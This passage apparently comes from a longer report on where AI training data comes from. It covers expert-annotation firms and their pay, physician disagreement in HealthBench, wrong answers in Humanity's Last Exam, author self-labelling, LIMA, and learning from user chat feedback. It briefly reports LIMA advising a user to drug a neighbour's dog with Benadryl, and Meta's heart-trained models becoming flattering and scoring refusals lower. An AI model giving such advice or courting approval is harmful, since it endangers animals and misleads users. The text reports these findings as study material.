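An error in a rubric has more effect than an error in a demonstration, because a rubric can score thousands of attempts while a demonstration shows the model only one answer. If the pharmacist had mistakenly named naproxen as the safer painkiller, every answer recommending it would earn two points, even though naproxen interacts with lithium the same way ibuprofen does. A rubric also covers only what its writer thought of. An answer that meets all four positive criteria but also recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol still scores 14 out of 14.

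### The market for expert data

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers and moved into training data after AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025 and, according to Foody, at $20 billion in November 2026. Surge AI was valued at $25 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates available. Handshake, a job site for people starting their careers, began steering its users towards training-data work in 2025, when job postings on the site had fallen by more than 16 percent in a year.

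The companies' workforce figures need careful reading. Foody counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but the company told reporters earlier in the year that about 30,000 worked on its platform each week. Angelo (2026) reported in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* that Mercor also advertised an average rate of $86 an hour and total pay of about $2 million a day. If those figures are all correct, the people working in a given week averaged only about five hours each.

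Pay varies widely by field. The highest rate in the table below comes from a November 2025 Bloomberg report, summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

| Work | Pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual experts, Mercor | From $10 | Angelo |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta, Mercor | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |
| Copywriting, through a recruiter for Mercor | From $45 | Dzieza |
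| Finance experts, Mercor | Up to $150 | Angelo |
| Start-up chief executives and venture capital partners, Surge AI | Up to $1,000 | Slashdot |

Companies in this market now use the term "expert" loosely. Mercor's contractors include people who tag videos, and other companies advertise for rental-counter clerks and for people who can explain the humour of young teenagers. Horgan (2026), in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, reproduces an email inviting him, a science journalist, to join Mercor's network of "Generalist" experts, who write prompts and reference answers and grade general reasoning. A developer's statement that experts made its data therefore means little unless the developer also specifies which experts did which tasks.

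Software does much of the recruiting. Applicants to Mercor talk on camera to an AI interviewer that asks about their experience, and staff review the result. Each extra interview costs the company very little, so it has no strong reason to limit the number of applicants. One worker told Dzieza that she had applied for dozens of projects and got three. This kind of interview can test what applicants know, but not whether they will stay careful after writing dozens of rubrics.

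Most of the money comes from a few buyers. Dzieza describes data companies competing for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars from about half a dozen AI developers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* makes the same point in its headline. Mercor is trying to widen its customer base. Foody says it now also serves large companies outside AI, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia to attract clients, including Chinese developers.

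The way developers order data also makes the work irregular. When a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, for example, it orders a batch of chemistry tasks. The data company recruits chemists, delivers the batch and pauses the project while the developer trains on it. The developer may then stop, switch to another supplier or ask for something slightly different. If the new tasks take longer than the data company estimated, the company cuts pay or asks people to work faster. Between February and April 2026, four platforms hired the screenwriter Ruth Fowler for a total of seven projects and dropped her from all of them (Longreads, 2026).

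These conditions can affect the data as well as the workers. Mercor cut one retail specialist's target time for a task from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and she turned to chatbots for help, although data companies forbid it. Another contractor said that supervisors answered requests for guidance with a meme telling people to use their judgement. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT, by contrast, could ask the researchers questions. Mercor's contractors usually don't know which developer they are working for or what the data is for, so they have to guess what the client would consider a good answer.

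### How often physicians agree on a rubric

Developers keep most expert-made training data private, so outsiders cannot check its accuracy. The best public evidence comes from two test sets, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. Both are meant to measure models rather than train them, but experts wrote them in much the same way as they write training data.

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and scores models' answers against rubrics written by physicians. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. To test the grading, OpenAI asked physicians whether answers met specific criteria, such as seeking more information when needed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186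 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

The physicians agreed on 77.5 percent of cases, but they marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 65 percent. Their kappa is therefore only about 0.36, close to that of Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who had no definition of quality to work from. The tasks and measures are too different to rank the two groups, but medical training and a written criterion do not guarantee agreement. In OpenAI's own analysis, physicians agreed with each other 55 to 75 percent of the time, presumably on a different measure, and their agreement with a model was in the same range.

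Borgohain and Mariathas then examined why the judgements varied. Differences between physicians, such as one being stricter than another, explained 2.4 percent of the variation. Differences between criteria, some of which are easier to meet than others, explained 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent depended on the particular case or on how a particular physician reacted to it. Replacing unusual graders would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most atypical physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

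Clearer prompts may help a little more. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording as when there was no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians recognise an open question. In the lithium item, the pharmacist could reduce disagreement by stating the person's age, dose and kidney function, but the gain would be modest because missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

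Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. This is partly circular, because the researchers used the physicians' votes to decide which answers were borderline, but the pattern was weaker but still present when they left out the votes on the case in question. Disagreement over one line of a scoring guide can still change a reward considerably. If one pharmacist accepts "see a doctor if you feel unwell" as a list of warning signs and another does not, the same answer to the lithium question scores either 1.00 or 0.79.

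### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a harder test of experts' reliability than a rubric, because its questions are supposed to have one correct answer, while two physicians can disagree about a rubric without either being wrong. According to Epoch AI, the exam has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Scale AI, one of the exam's two makers, reported that models answered fewer than 10 percent of the questions correctly when it launched in early 2025.

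Some of those failures came from errors in the exam. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research and found that about 29 percent were wrong or misleading. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The exam's makers then had experts review a sample of health-related questions and put the error rate at 18 percent, or 25 percent if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

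A later audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts checked every question and answer, the auditors ran several models on each question up to eight times, and experts at the auditors' own company, Alibaba, made the final decisions. They approved 668 items as originally released. Two independent teams proposed corrections for the items that seemed repairable, and 1,143 corrected items passed a second check. The remaining 689 are uncertain, often because the auditors lacked the specialist knowledge to settle them.

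Many of these corrections concerned only the explanation or the formatting, so the totals do not mean that experts got three quarters of the answers wrong. The models' scores give a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on the text questions whose wording or answer the auditors had changed, and 10 points on the text questions overall. The other models' gains were in similar proportion, so the auditors must have changed about a quarter of the text questions in a way that affected the score.

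One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The question was how often a model would accept tokens proposed by an identical model. The official answer was less than 100 percent, because of tiny numerical differences between computing operations, but in theory the answer is exactly 100 percent. The contributor plainly knew the subject but confused a detail of the hardware with a property of the method. In another question, the official answer gave an energy the wrong sign.

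The audit used models to help find suspicious answers, so it could have missed errors that the models shared with the official answers, and the models' answers may have influenced the experts who decided. Corrections have continued since. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes HLE-Rolling, a version that the exam's other maker, the Center for AI Safety, keeps updating with outside experts' comments.

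### Why hard questions collect wrong answers

The exam's organisers accepted only questions that leading models failed, but a model can be marked wrong because the official answer is wrong. The filter therefore removes a much larger share of good questions than of bad ones.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and a model correctly answers 80 percent of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes those 760 questions, leaving 190 sound ones. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions stay, because even a correct response doesn't match the official answer. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent (50 of 240). If a stronger model correctly answers 95 percent of the sound questions, only about 48 of them remain, and about half of the collection is faulty.

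Fairly careful experts could therefore produce error rates of 18 to 29 percent, and these rates do not show how often professionals make mistakes in ordinary work. They are more worrying as a guide to errors in training data, because data companies also pay experts to write "stumpers", prompts that make the client's model fail. A contributor who has spent hours looking for a stumper also has little reason to check whether the model was right after all.

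A second expert can catch some errors by solving the question without seeing the first expert's answer, though this takes longer than reading a finished solution and judging it plausible. Reviewers can also use the models' confidence to decide which questions to check. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected, the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy much better after the correction, which suggests that the models had often given correct answers with high confidence and been marked wrong.

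### Finding tasks that models still fail

Good tasks that models fail are getting harder to write. A linguistics expert told The Information in 2025 that he had found three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model could not do, but only one or two that its successor, GPT-5, could not do. Dzieza spoke to a linguist who had a similar experience late that year. The model found the right papers however obscure the theory or language he asked about. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best, and the project ended.

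When experts find fewer tasks each week, each task costs more even if pay stays the same. At an assumed $50 an hour and 30 hours a week, a task costs $375 to $500 if an expert finds three or four a week, and $750 to $1,500 if the expert finds one or two. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so short questions that expose a real weakness are probably scarcer now.

Simulated workplaces are one way to test whether a model can handle long tasks. A model that can answer any single question about accounting may still lose track of a figure that changes between the third meeting and the final forecast. But longer tasks need longer rubrics, which give experts more criteria to get wrong or disagree about.

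By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 also scored higher on HealthBench than physicians who wrote ideal answers unaided. The test rewards written answers that cover many points, which physicians rarely write at work, so the higher scores do not make the models better doctors. But training a strong model to imitate the physicians' answers might have lowered its score, so for such models experts may be more useful for judging answers than for writing them.

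### Mistakes that only an expert can see

Experts are most useful when a mistake could do serious harm and looks fine to non-experts. "Ibuprofen is fine for a week if you take it with food" sounds clear, friendly and confident. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in answers with a confident tone. When most laypeople miss a danger, adding more of them to the vote doesn't help, so one pharmacist who catches it nine times out of ten is more reliable than a crowd of any size.

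Physicians disagree mainly over borderline answers, and advice that could poison someone is rarely borderline, so their disagreement does little to weaken this argument. The argument does not apply to tasks that most people can do, such as rating the emotion in headlines. A pharmacist has no special ability to judge whether a reply sounds kind, so a developer can use cheaper raters to judge tone and clarity. How much that saves depends on what each source charges for equally good data.

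Expert time is most valuable on the rubric lines where a mistake would have serious consequences. In the lithium item, a second pharmacist should answer the question before seeing the first one's rubric. They should then check the rubric's advice about painkillers more carefully than its wording, because training would reward the model every time it repeated a mistake in that advice.

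## Authors who label their own text, and researchers who label their own datasets

Some researchers ask writers to label their own text, because writers know things about it that an expert reader may not. A pharmacist can tell whether a painkiller is safe, for example, but not whether the person asking about it is frightened or just curious. "Author-annotated" can describe this kind of labelling, but it can also mean that researchers wrote or labelled the dataset for their own paper. Researchers who label a dataset usually judge other people's text by rules they helped to write, and they make different kinds of mistake from writers reporting on their own minds.

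### Asking writers what they meant

Author labelling is most useful when intention matters and the words don't reveal it. *Donate or Create?* (2025) lists earlier collections for detecting lies, sarcasm and emotion, and notes that a hashtag can sometimes serve as the author's own label. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which annotators trying to recognise sarcasm scored an F1 of 0.616 against the authors' intentions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when annotators miss sarcastic texts or flag sincere ones.

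Ma and colleagues collected their own labels while people used a chatbot run by the company Echo Group. A small language model checked whether each message related to something worth asking about, such as the user's mood or plans to buy something. If it did, a pop-up showed four questions that a model had just written, and the user answered each with one click or one word. Users gave 185,548 answers in October and November 2025.

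Language models and experts matched users about equally often on questions about feelings. The 1,962 questions came from 327 of these users, six from each. The experts labelled only 300 of the questions. Mechanical Turk workers labelled all of them and matched users less often, though still more often than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

| Who labelled | Matched the user | Agreement with each other (kappa) | Cost per label | Time per label |
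|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | – | – | $0.08 | 10 seconds |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 33.2 percent | 0.07 | $0.17 | 18.2 seconds |
| Experts | 42.3 percent | 0.12 | $0.19 | 34 seconds |
| Language models | 42.8 percent | 0.36 | Not reported | Not reported |

The paper's text swaps the accuracy figures for experts and models, but they are too close for this to matter.

Three annotators of each kind labelled each question. Based on the paper's breakdown, a vote would have scored roughly 42 percent for the models, 41 for the experts and 34 for the Mechanical Turk workers, about the same as a single annotator of each kind. Voting added little because the text often didn't contain the answer.

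The questions also made matching harder. One asked how a user felt about the smell that a coffee hair dye might leave. The options included "A bit annoyed" and "Wanting to avoid it". A person could easily feel both, so an outsider who understood the user perfectly might still have picked the wrong one.

### Whether the writers' answers carry information

A mismatch between outsiders' guesses and a user's answers means little if users click at random. To check for this, Ma and colleagues gave a model five questions a user had answered, along with the answers, and asked it to predict that user's answer to a new one. They then repeated the test with guesses from experts, language models or Mechanical Turk workers in place of the user's answers. The largest of the three models they tried was right 46.9 percent of the time with the user's own answers, 43.6 percent with the experts' guesses, 42.7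 percent with the language models' and 40.8 percent with the Mechanical Turk workers'. The user's own answers also gave the highest accuracy with the other two models, although with the smallest one the lead over the experts' guesses was only 1.5 points, small enough to be due to chance.

This test favours the user's answers, because they are used to predict another answer from the same person. Someone who always clicks the most cheerful option would be easy to predict whatever they felt. But the user's answers helped most when they came from the same conversation as the new question, which a fixed clicking habit would not explain. The answers therefore seem to carry some information about how the person felt at the time.

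Another reason for caution is that three of the paper's six authors belong to Echo Group, which also offers the labelling service to other researchers. Users earned money for every answer, and the company banned some for sending messages just to trigger more questions. The Mechanical Turk workers finished a survey meant to take 30 minutes in about nine, enough time to read only about 50 words of each conversation. Their low score may be due as much to haste as to the difficulty of reading someone else's feelings.

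The paper reports that Echo Group used the labels to train a system that chooses advertisements, and that users clicked on 7.52 percent of these advertisements, compared with 1.40 percent of another firm's banners. The paper calls this a 537 percent improvement, but the click rate was 5.37 times as high, which is an increase of 437 percent. A model also rewrote Echo Group's advertisements to fit each conversation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the author labels.

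### When the author's label is the cheap one

The price of eight cents covers only the payment to a user who is already using the chatbot and has just written the message, not the cost of running a chatbot that attracts thousands of people. The experts were volunteers, so their price is also a guess, based on an assumed wage of $20 an hour. At $86 an hour, the average Mercor advertised, 34 seconds of an expert's time would cost about 81 cents.

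Researchers who have to recruit the authors pay more per label, but can pay less per text. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand emotions, paid £4.20 for a label from the person who had the experience and £1.68 for a label from an outsider. It used five outsiders per story, so their labels cost £8.40 per story, twice as much as the author's. One author is enough for a question about the author's feelings, but researchers usually need several outsiders so that they can take a vote.

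### How badly outsiders misread a post

Evidence from researchers with no stake in a labelling service supports the same conclusion. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from the 123 Americans who wrote them. The writers marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or marked it neutral. Five language models and six crowdworkers then labelled each post. Three of the crowdworkers shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the writer in at least two of these.

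Averaged across the emotions, the models had an F1 score of 0.40, the similar crowdworkers 0.32 and the dissimilar ones 0.28. The models did better because they found about half of the emotions that authors had marked, while the similar crowdworkers found 29 percent and the dissimilar ones 24 percent. When the models named an emotion, they were no more likely than the crowdworkers to be right. On at least half of the posts, the majority vote of the dissimilar crowdworkers included none of the emotions that the author had marked.

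Outsiders did well when a post named the feeling or said "thank you", but badly on posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", whose author had labelled it with love, excitement and optimism. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports similarly poor agreement in customer-service chats, about 0.21 on a chance-corrected scale. Some customers who said they were annoyed seemed neutral to outsiders.

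The people who wrote the posts probably caused some of the mismatch in Li and colleagues' study. They were labelling posts up to a year old, and many of the worst matches were posts they had marked "neutral" despite plainly emotional wording. The researchers suspected that some labels were careless but kept them, because nobody else could check what an author had felt. This is a general weakness of author labelling. Careless crowdworkers can be spotted because they disagree with other workers, but a post has only one author, so kappa can't be calculated.

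### LIMA and the claim that few examples are enough

Researchers who write their own training data have full control over it. The best-known case is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 demonstrations. The researchers took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks and wrote the other 200 themselves. (The paper's introduction gives 250, apparently counting the adapted ones.) They kept to one tone in the answers they wrote, many of which acknowledge the question before answering it. Early experiments suggested that this consistency improved the model, and a large group of strangers would have found it hard to achieve.

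Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with other models' answers. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and usually preferred it to the answer of a similar model trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches it a style, which takes few examples.

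The LIMA researchers also wrote 230 of the test prompts. One group wrote training prompts and another wrote test prompts, but according to a footnote, the groups had been in close contact and their shared assumptions are visible in the data. The test therefore favoured questions that would occur to AI researchers and their friends. The training set also had only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended the antihistamine Benadryl and explained how to give it.

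Later research supports the claim about style but not the idea that a few examples are enough for everything. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of a newer model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of a set of similar problems, and the maths copy solved 46.5 percent. But GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 percent of the time when it compared the two. In further tests, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with thousands more. All three researchers did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data, but groups without that interest have found much the same.

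*LIMO* (2025) revived the claim for mathematical reasoning, reporting that a model trained on 817 examples scored 57.1 percent on a hard mathematics competition. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, then trained the same starting model on several datasets, and their own set of 1.2 million examples produced better results than LIMO's in mathematics, programming and science. Small sets can also make a model less predictable. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained on 600 to 800 examples had similar test scores but differed widely in how well they recovered from a misleading line of reasoning. Models trained on 8,000 or more examples varied little.

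*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' performance was still rising at 100,000 training examples. Careful selection still mattered, since training on these examples gave results 3.9 percentage points higher than training on a rival set of 264,000. Models wrote the answers in both OpenThoughts collections, because no research team could write that many by hand.

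*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* suggests how both sides can be partly right. The researchers measured how much added information a model needs to reach a given score. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, but getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or even gigabytes. So a few hundred examples by careful researchers can teach a model how to answer and bring out some abilities it already has, but they are a poor way to teach it difficult skills.

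### Researchers as annotators

Researchers also label text that other people wrote. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined 74 machine-learning papers in social computing that used newly labelled data. The papers' own authors did the labelling in 22 of them, more than any other group.

Researchers who label their own data know the guidelines better than anyone they could hire, and can rewrite a rule as soon as it proves ambiguous. The work can still be expensive and the labels inconsistent. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines how incompletely papers describe their annotators. For this study, twelve academics, from master's students to professors, ran pilot rounds and discussed the rules at length. At least two of them labelled each paper, and a third settled disputes. The work covered 41 papers and took staff time worth about €6,300, but their agreement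 before they settled disputes was only 0.585 on a chance-corrected scale. They also dropped 20 other papers that were too complex or whose structure they couldn't agree on, so the finished set under-represents the hardest cases.

LIMA found that its authors were no more consistent than crowdworkers at comparing answers. On 50 comparisons, the authors agreed with one another 78 percent of the time and the crowdworkers 82 percent, a gap of about two comparisons.

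A more serious risk is that researchers know which result they hope for. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that annotators faced with an unclear case tend to favour the label that fits their first judgement, and that reviewers do the same. Suppose two researchers expect a new model to flatter users more than an old one. They label 100 answers from each model, and 20 in each set are borderline. If they count 14 of the new model's borderline answers as flattery but only 10 of the old model's, they will report a gap of four percentage points even though the models may behave identically. Because both researchers lean the same way, their agreement score (kappa) could still be high.

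*Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) relied on two of its authors to sort the claims in 96 story summaries into objective and subjective. It found that most of the claims earlier annotators had marked as unfaithful to the story were subjective. This may well be right, but it rests on the judgement of people who had proposed the distinction. Researchers can reduce the risk of bias by hiding which model wrote each answer and by having outsiders label a sample. LIMA used crowdworkers for its main comparison, which makes that result more credible than its authors' own verdict that half of 50 answers were excellent.

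### What an author can settle

The person who asked about the barking dog knows best whether they were joking, how angry they were and which of two answers they would have preferred. They may well have preferred the answer involving Benadryl, and that would be a valid record of their preference. But a reward model trained on enough such records would learn to favour harmful advice, such as how to drug someone else's pet. The same problem arises when users rate a chatbot's answers.

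Authors can't settle some questions about their own text. A vet should judge whether Benadryl is safe for a dog, and a person planning something that affects a neighbour shouldn't decide alone whether it wrongs them. Ma and colleagues accept this limit, and give hate speech as a case where a third party has to judge the harm. Readers are also better judges of how a message comes across. A model that detects when a customer is annoyed needs the customer's own label, but a model that checks whether an email sounds rude needs labels from people who receive such emails.

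Even an author's label for their own feelings is not conclusive, though it is the best evidence available. People use the same emotion word to mean different things, some have trouble telling their own emotions apart, and the wording and timing of a question can change the answer.

Researchers have similar authority over categories they invented. If a researcher's guideline counts every refusal as safe, the researcher can confirm that a label follows the guideline, but needs evidence from outside the dataset to find out whether the refusal protected anyone.

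## Users: conversations, ratings and public posts

Most people who supply training data do so unintentionally. They answer a stranger's question on a forum, ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula, or complain that it missed the point. Developers value this material because it comes from people with real problems and would be too expensive to commission in the same quantities. Its main weakness is that users reward answers they like, and they often asked because they didn't know the right answer, so they may not notice when the one they get is wrong.

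### Public posts and their votes

A forum page records a question, the replies and the votes for each reply. A developer can make a demonstration by pairing the question with a good reply, as in LIMA. To make preference data, the developer takes two replies to the question and marks the one with more votes as the chosen answer.

Votes depend partly on timing, because early replies get more readers. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit, therefore includes only pairs in which the later reply had more votes. But a vote doesn't show why someone liked a reply, and a good joke can get more votes than a correct explanation. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues got weak results from training on this dataset.

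The data leaves out readers who never vote and people who avoid the forum. It also doesn't show whether the person who asked was satisfied, since their vote counts the same as anyone else's.

### Logged conversations

A chat log records what the user typed, what the model answered and what the user typed next. Companies keep most of their logs private, but researchers have released some large collections. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their transcripts. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a public demo of the model Vicuna and from the voting site Chatbot Arena. For OpenAssistant Conversations, released in 2023, volunteers wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's replies.

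| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 1,039,785 conversations, 478,498 of them in English | Mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | About a million conversations from up to 210,000 internet addresses | 25 models |
| OpenAssistant Conversations | About 161,000 messages in 35 languages | More than 13,000 volunteers, who also wrote the prompts |

The WildChat counts come from *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) and the LMSYS figures from *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026).

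Developers often make demonstrations from a log by keeping the user's question and replacing the answer, as the Olmo 3 team did with WildChat. A model trained on the original answers would learn GPT-3.5's mistakes. Replies from OpenAssistant can be used as demonstrations unchanged. OpenAssistant's volunteers also ranked alternative replies to the same message, so developers can take preference pairs directly from the rankings.

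Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, note that visitors to the LMSYS sites came mainly to test models, so their conversations are shorter and contain more odd or ill-defined tasks. WildChat's users brought longer and more complex requests from daily life. Some groups of users are also visible in the data. *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster of WildChat conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney and a cluster of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations about chemistry.

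WildChat includes only people who found its page on Hugging Face, a site used mostly by AI developers, and were willing to share their transcripts. Most of OpenAssistant's volunteers were young men. Heavy users can also dominate a dataset. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which examines the larger WildChat-4.8M release, removed 3,099 addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 each. The study also excluded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid huge spikes of traffic that mostly wasn't conversation.

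Even so, a company's own logs contain problems that users really had, whereas a paid writer has to imagine them. Few writers would invent the half-pasted error message and irritated tone of someone whose computer has just crashed. The scale is also far beyond any annotation project. *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation by Cox (2026) for the news site 404 Media, reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If each of them got one answer a week and rated one answer in a thousand, OpenAI would receive about 900,000 ratings a week.

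### Thumbs, edits and complaints

Some feedback is direct, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. A developer can train a reward model to predict it, or use a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Other feedback is implied by what the user does next. If someone edits a drafted email before sending it, the edited version can become the chosen answer and the draft the rejected one. If someone asks for a shorter reply, the developer can have a model write one and pair it with the original. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) lists several datasets that turn chat logs into preference pairs or satisfaction scores.

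Liu and colleagues hand-labelled 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Later in a conversation, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. Users rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake, explained how to fix it or asked for something missing. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36 percent of the messages containing feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. A current model would probably do better.

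This data leaves out users who don't report problems. Some give up and close the window. Others believe a wrong answer, say thank you and leave, so the error can be logged as a success.

### Whether feedback improves a model

Liu and colleagues tested whether using the content of complaints improves training data. They collected questions whose original answers had drawn a complaint, and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once from scratch and once using the complaint. They trained small models on 20,000 answers of each kind. For comparison, they trained others on fresh answers to randomly chosen questions. The table shows the results for one model, Mistral-7B, with questions from WildChat.

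| Training data | Score on short questions (MT-Bench) | Score on long, complex questions (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random questions, answered from scratch | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Questions that led to complaints, answered from scratch | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same questions, answered using the complaint | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Most of the improvement came from copying a better model. Using the complaints improved results slightly on short questions but made them much worse on long ones. The second model, Vicuna-7B, showed the same pattern with smaller differences. One possible reason for the worse results is that WildBench requests are already clear, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

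Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid writing new answers. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the original answer:

signal = log(probability after seeing the user's reply / probability before).

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user repeats that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, which falls to 0.06 when the complaint is included in its input. The training signal is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, so training makes the comma less likely. The probability of "YES" barely changes, so that word gets almost no penalty. The method doesn't need a rater or a reward model, but the model must be able to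 interpret the complaint.

Researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, by between 0.8 and 2.6 percentage points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 on difficult programming and maths questions. Neither of the two Olmo 3 versions gained as much as two points on any test. These gains are modest, but the conversations already existed and nobody had to label them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that a related method, which also uses a person's earlier conversations, clearly improved how well the model served that person.

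Researchers still disagree about whether earlier studies underrated user feedback because they used models as judges. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and asked two models to improve the original answers, with and without the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem 89 percent of the time with the complaint and 70 percent without it, and the smaller model 53 and 26 percent. When only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong model comparing the two versions picked the fixed one in just 34 percent of the larger model's cases and 54 percent of the smaller model's.

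Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When their reward model scored answers against the original question alone, it preferred the answer that used the complaint 19 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent when it also had the complaint.

The 2026 figures for real conversations are shaky, though. Another model judged whether a problem was fixed by checking whether the new answer addressed the user's complaint, which is much easier for a model that has read the complaint. On 63 real cases, this check agreed poorly with a human's judgement (kappa 0.24). It was much more reliable on answers the researchers had deliberately damaged (kappa 0.81). On those answers, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3 to 95.6 percent and the smaller one's from 42.7 to 77.9 percent. So a complaint does help a model repair an answer. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train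 any models on the repaired answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether such training would give later users better answers.

Many complaints shouldn't change the answers other users get. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a fair complaint, but most people who ask for a pasta recipe don't want a vegan one. The software Don-Yehiya and colleagues used classified only 48 percent of the complaints it found as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

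### Approval and correctness

A thumbs-up can mean that an answer was true, kind, funny, or what the user wanted to hear. Paid raters also reward flattery, but they usually have instructions and no personal stake in the question, while users may strongly want a particular answer. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Liu and colleagues found people praising a model for going along with harmful requests, apparently to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore train the model to go along with such requests.

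Meta tested this kind of reward on its own users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 percent of messages, often when saying goodbye or after conversations about companionship and personal writing. Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on the first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week.

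The researchers combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried three weights for hearts. Compared with a model trained without the hearts reward, a small weight raised the rate of hearts from real users by 9.7 percent, and a larger one by 28 percent. If the starting rate was about one heart per thousand messages, a 28 percent increase brings it to fewer than 1.3, so the developer was changing every answer to win over a tiny fraction of users.

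The heart-trained models also scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the model without the heart reward. Their tone became more cheerful, and heavy training on hearts could produce endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Filtering such cases out of the data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

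### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

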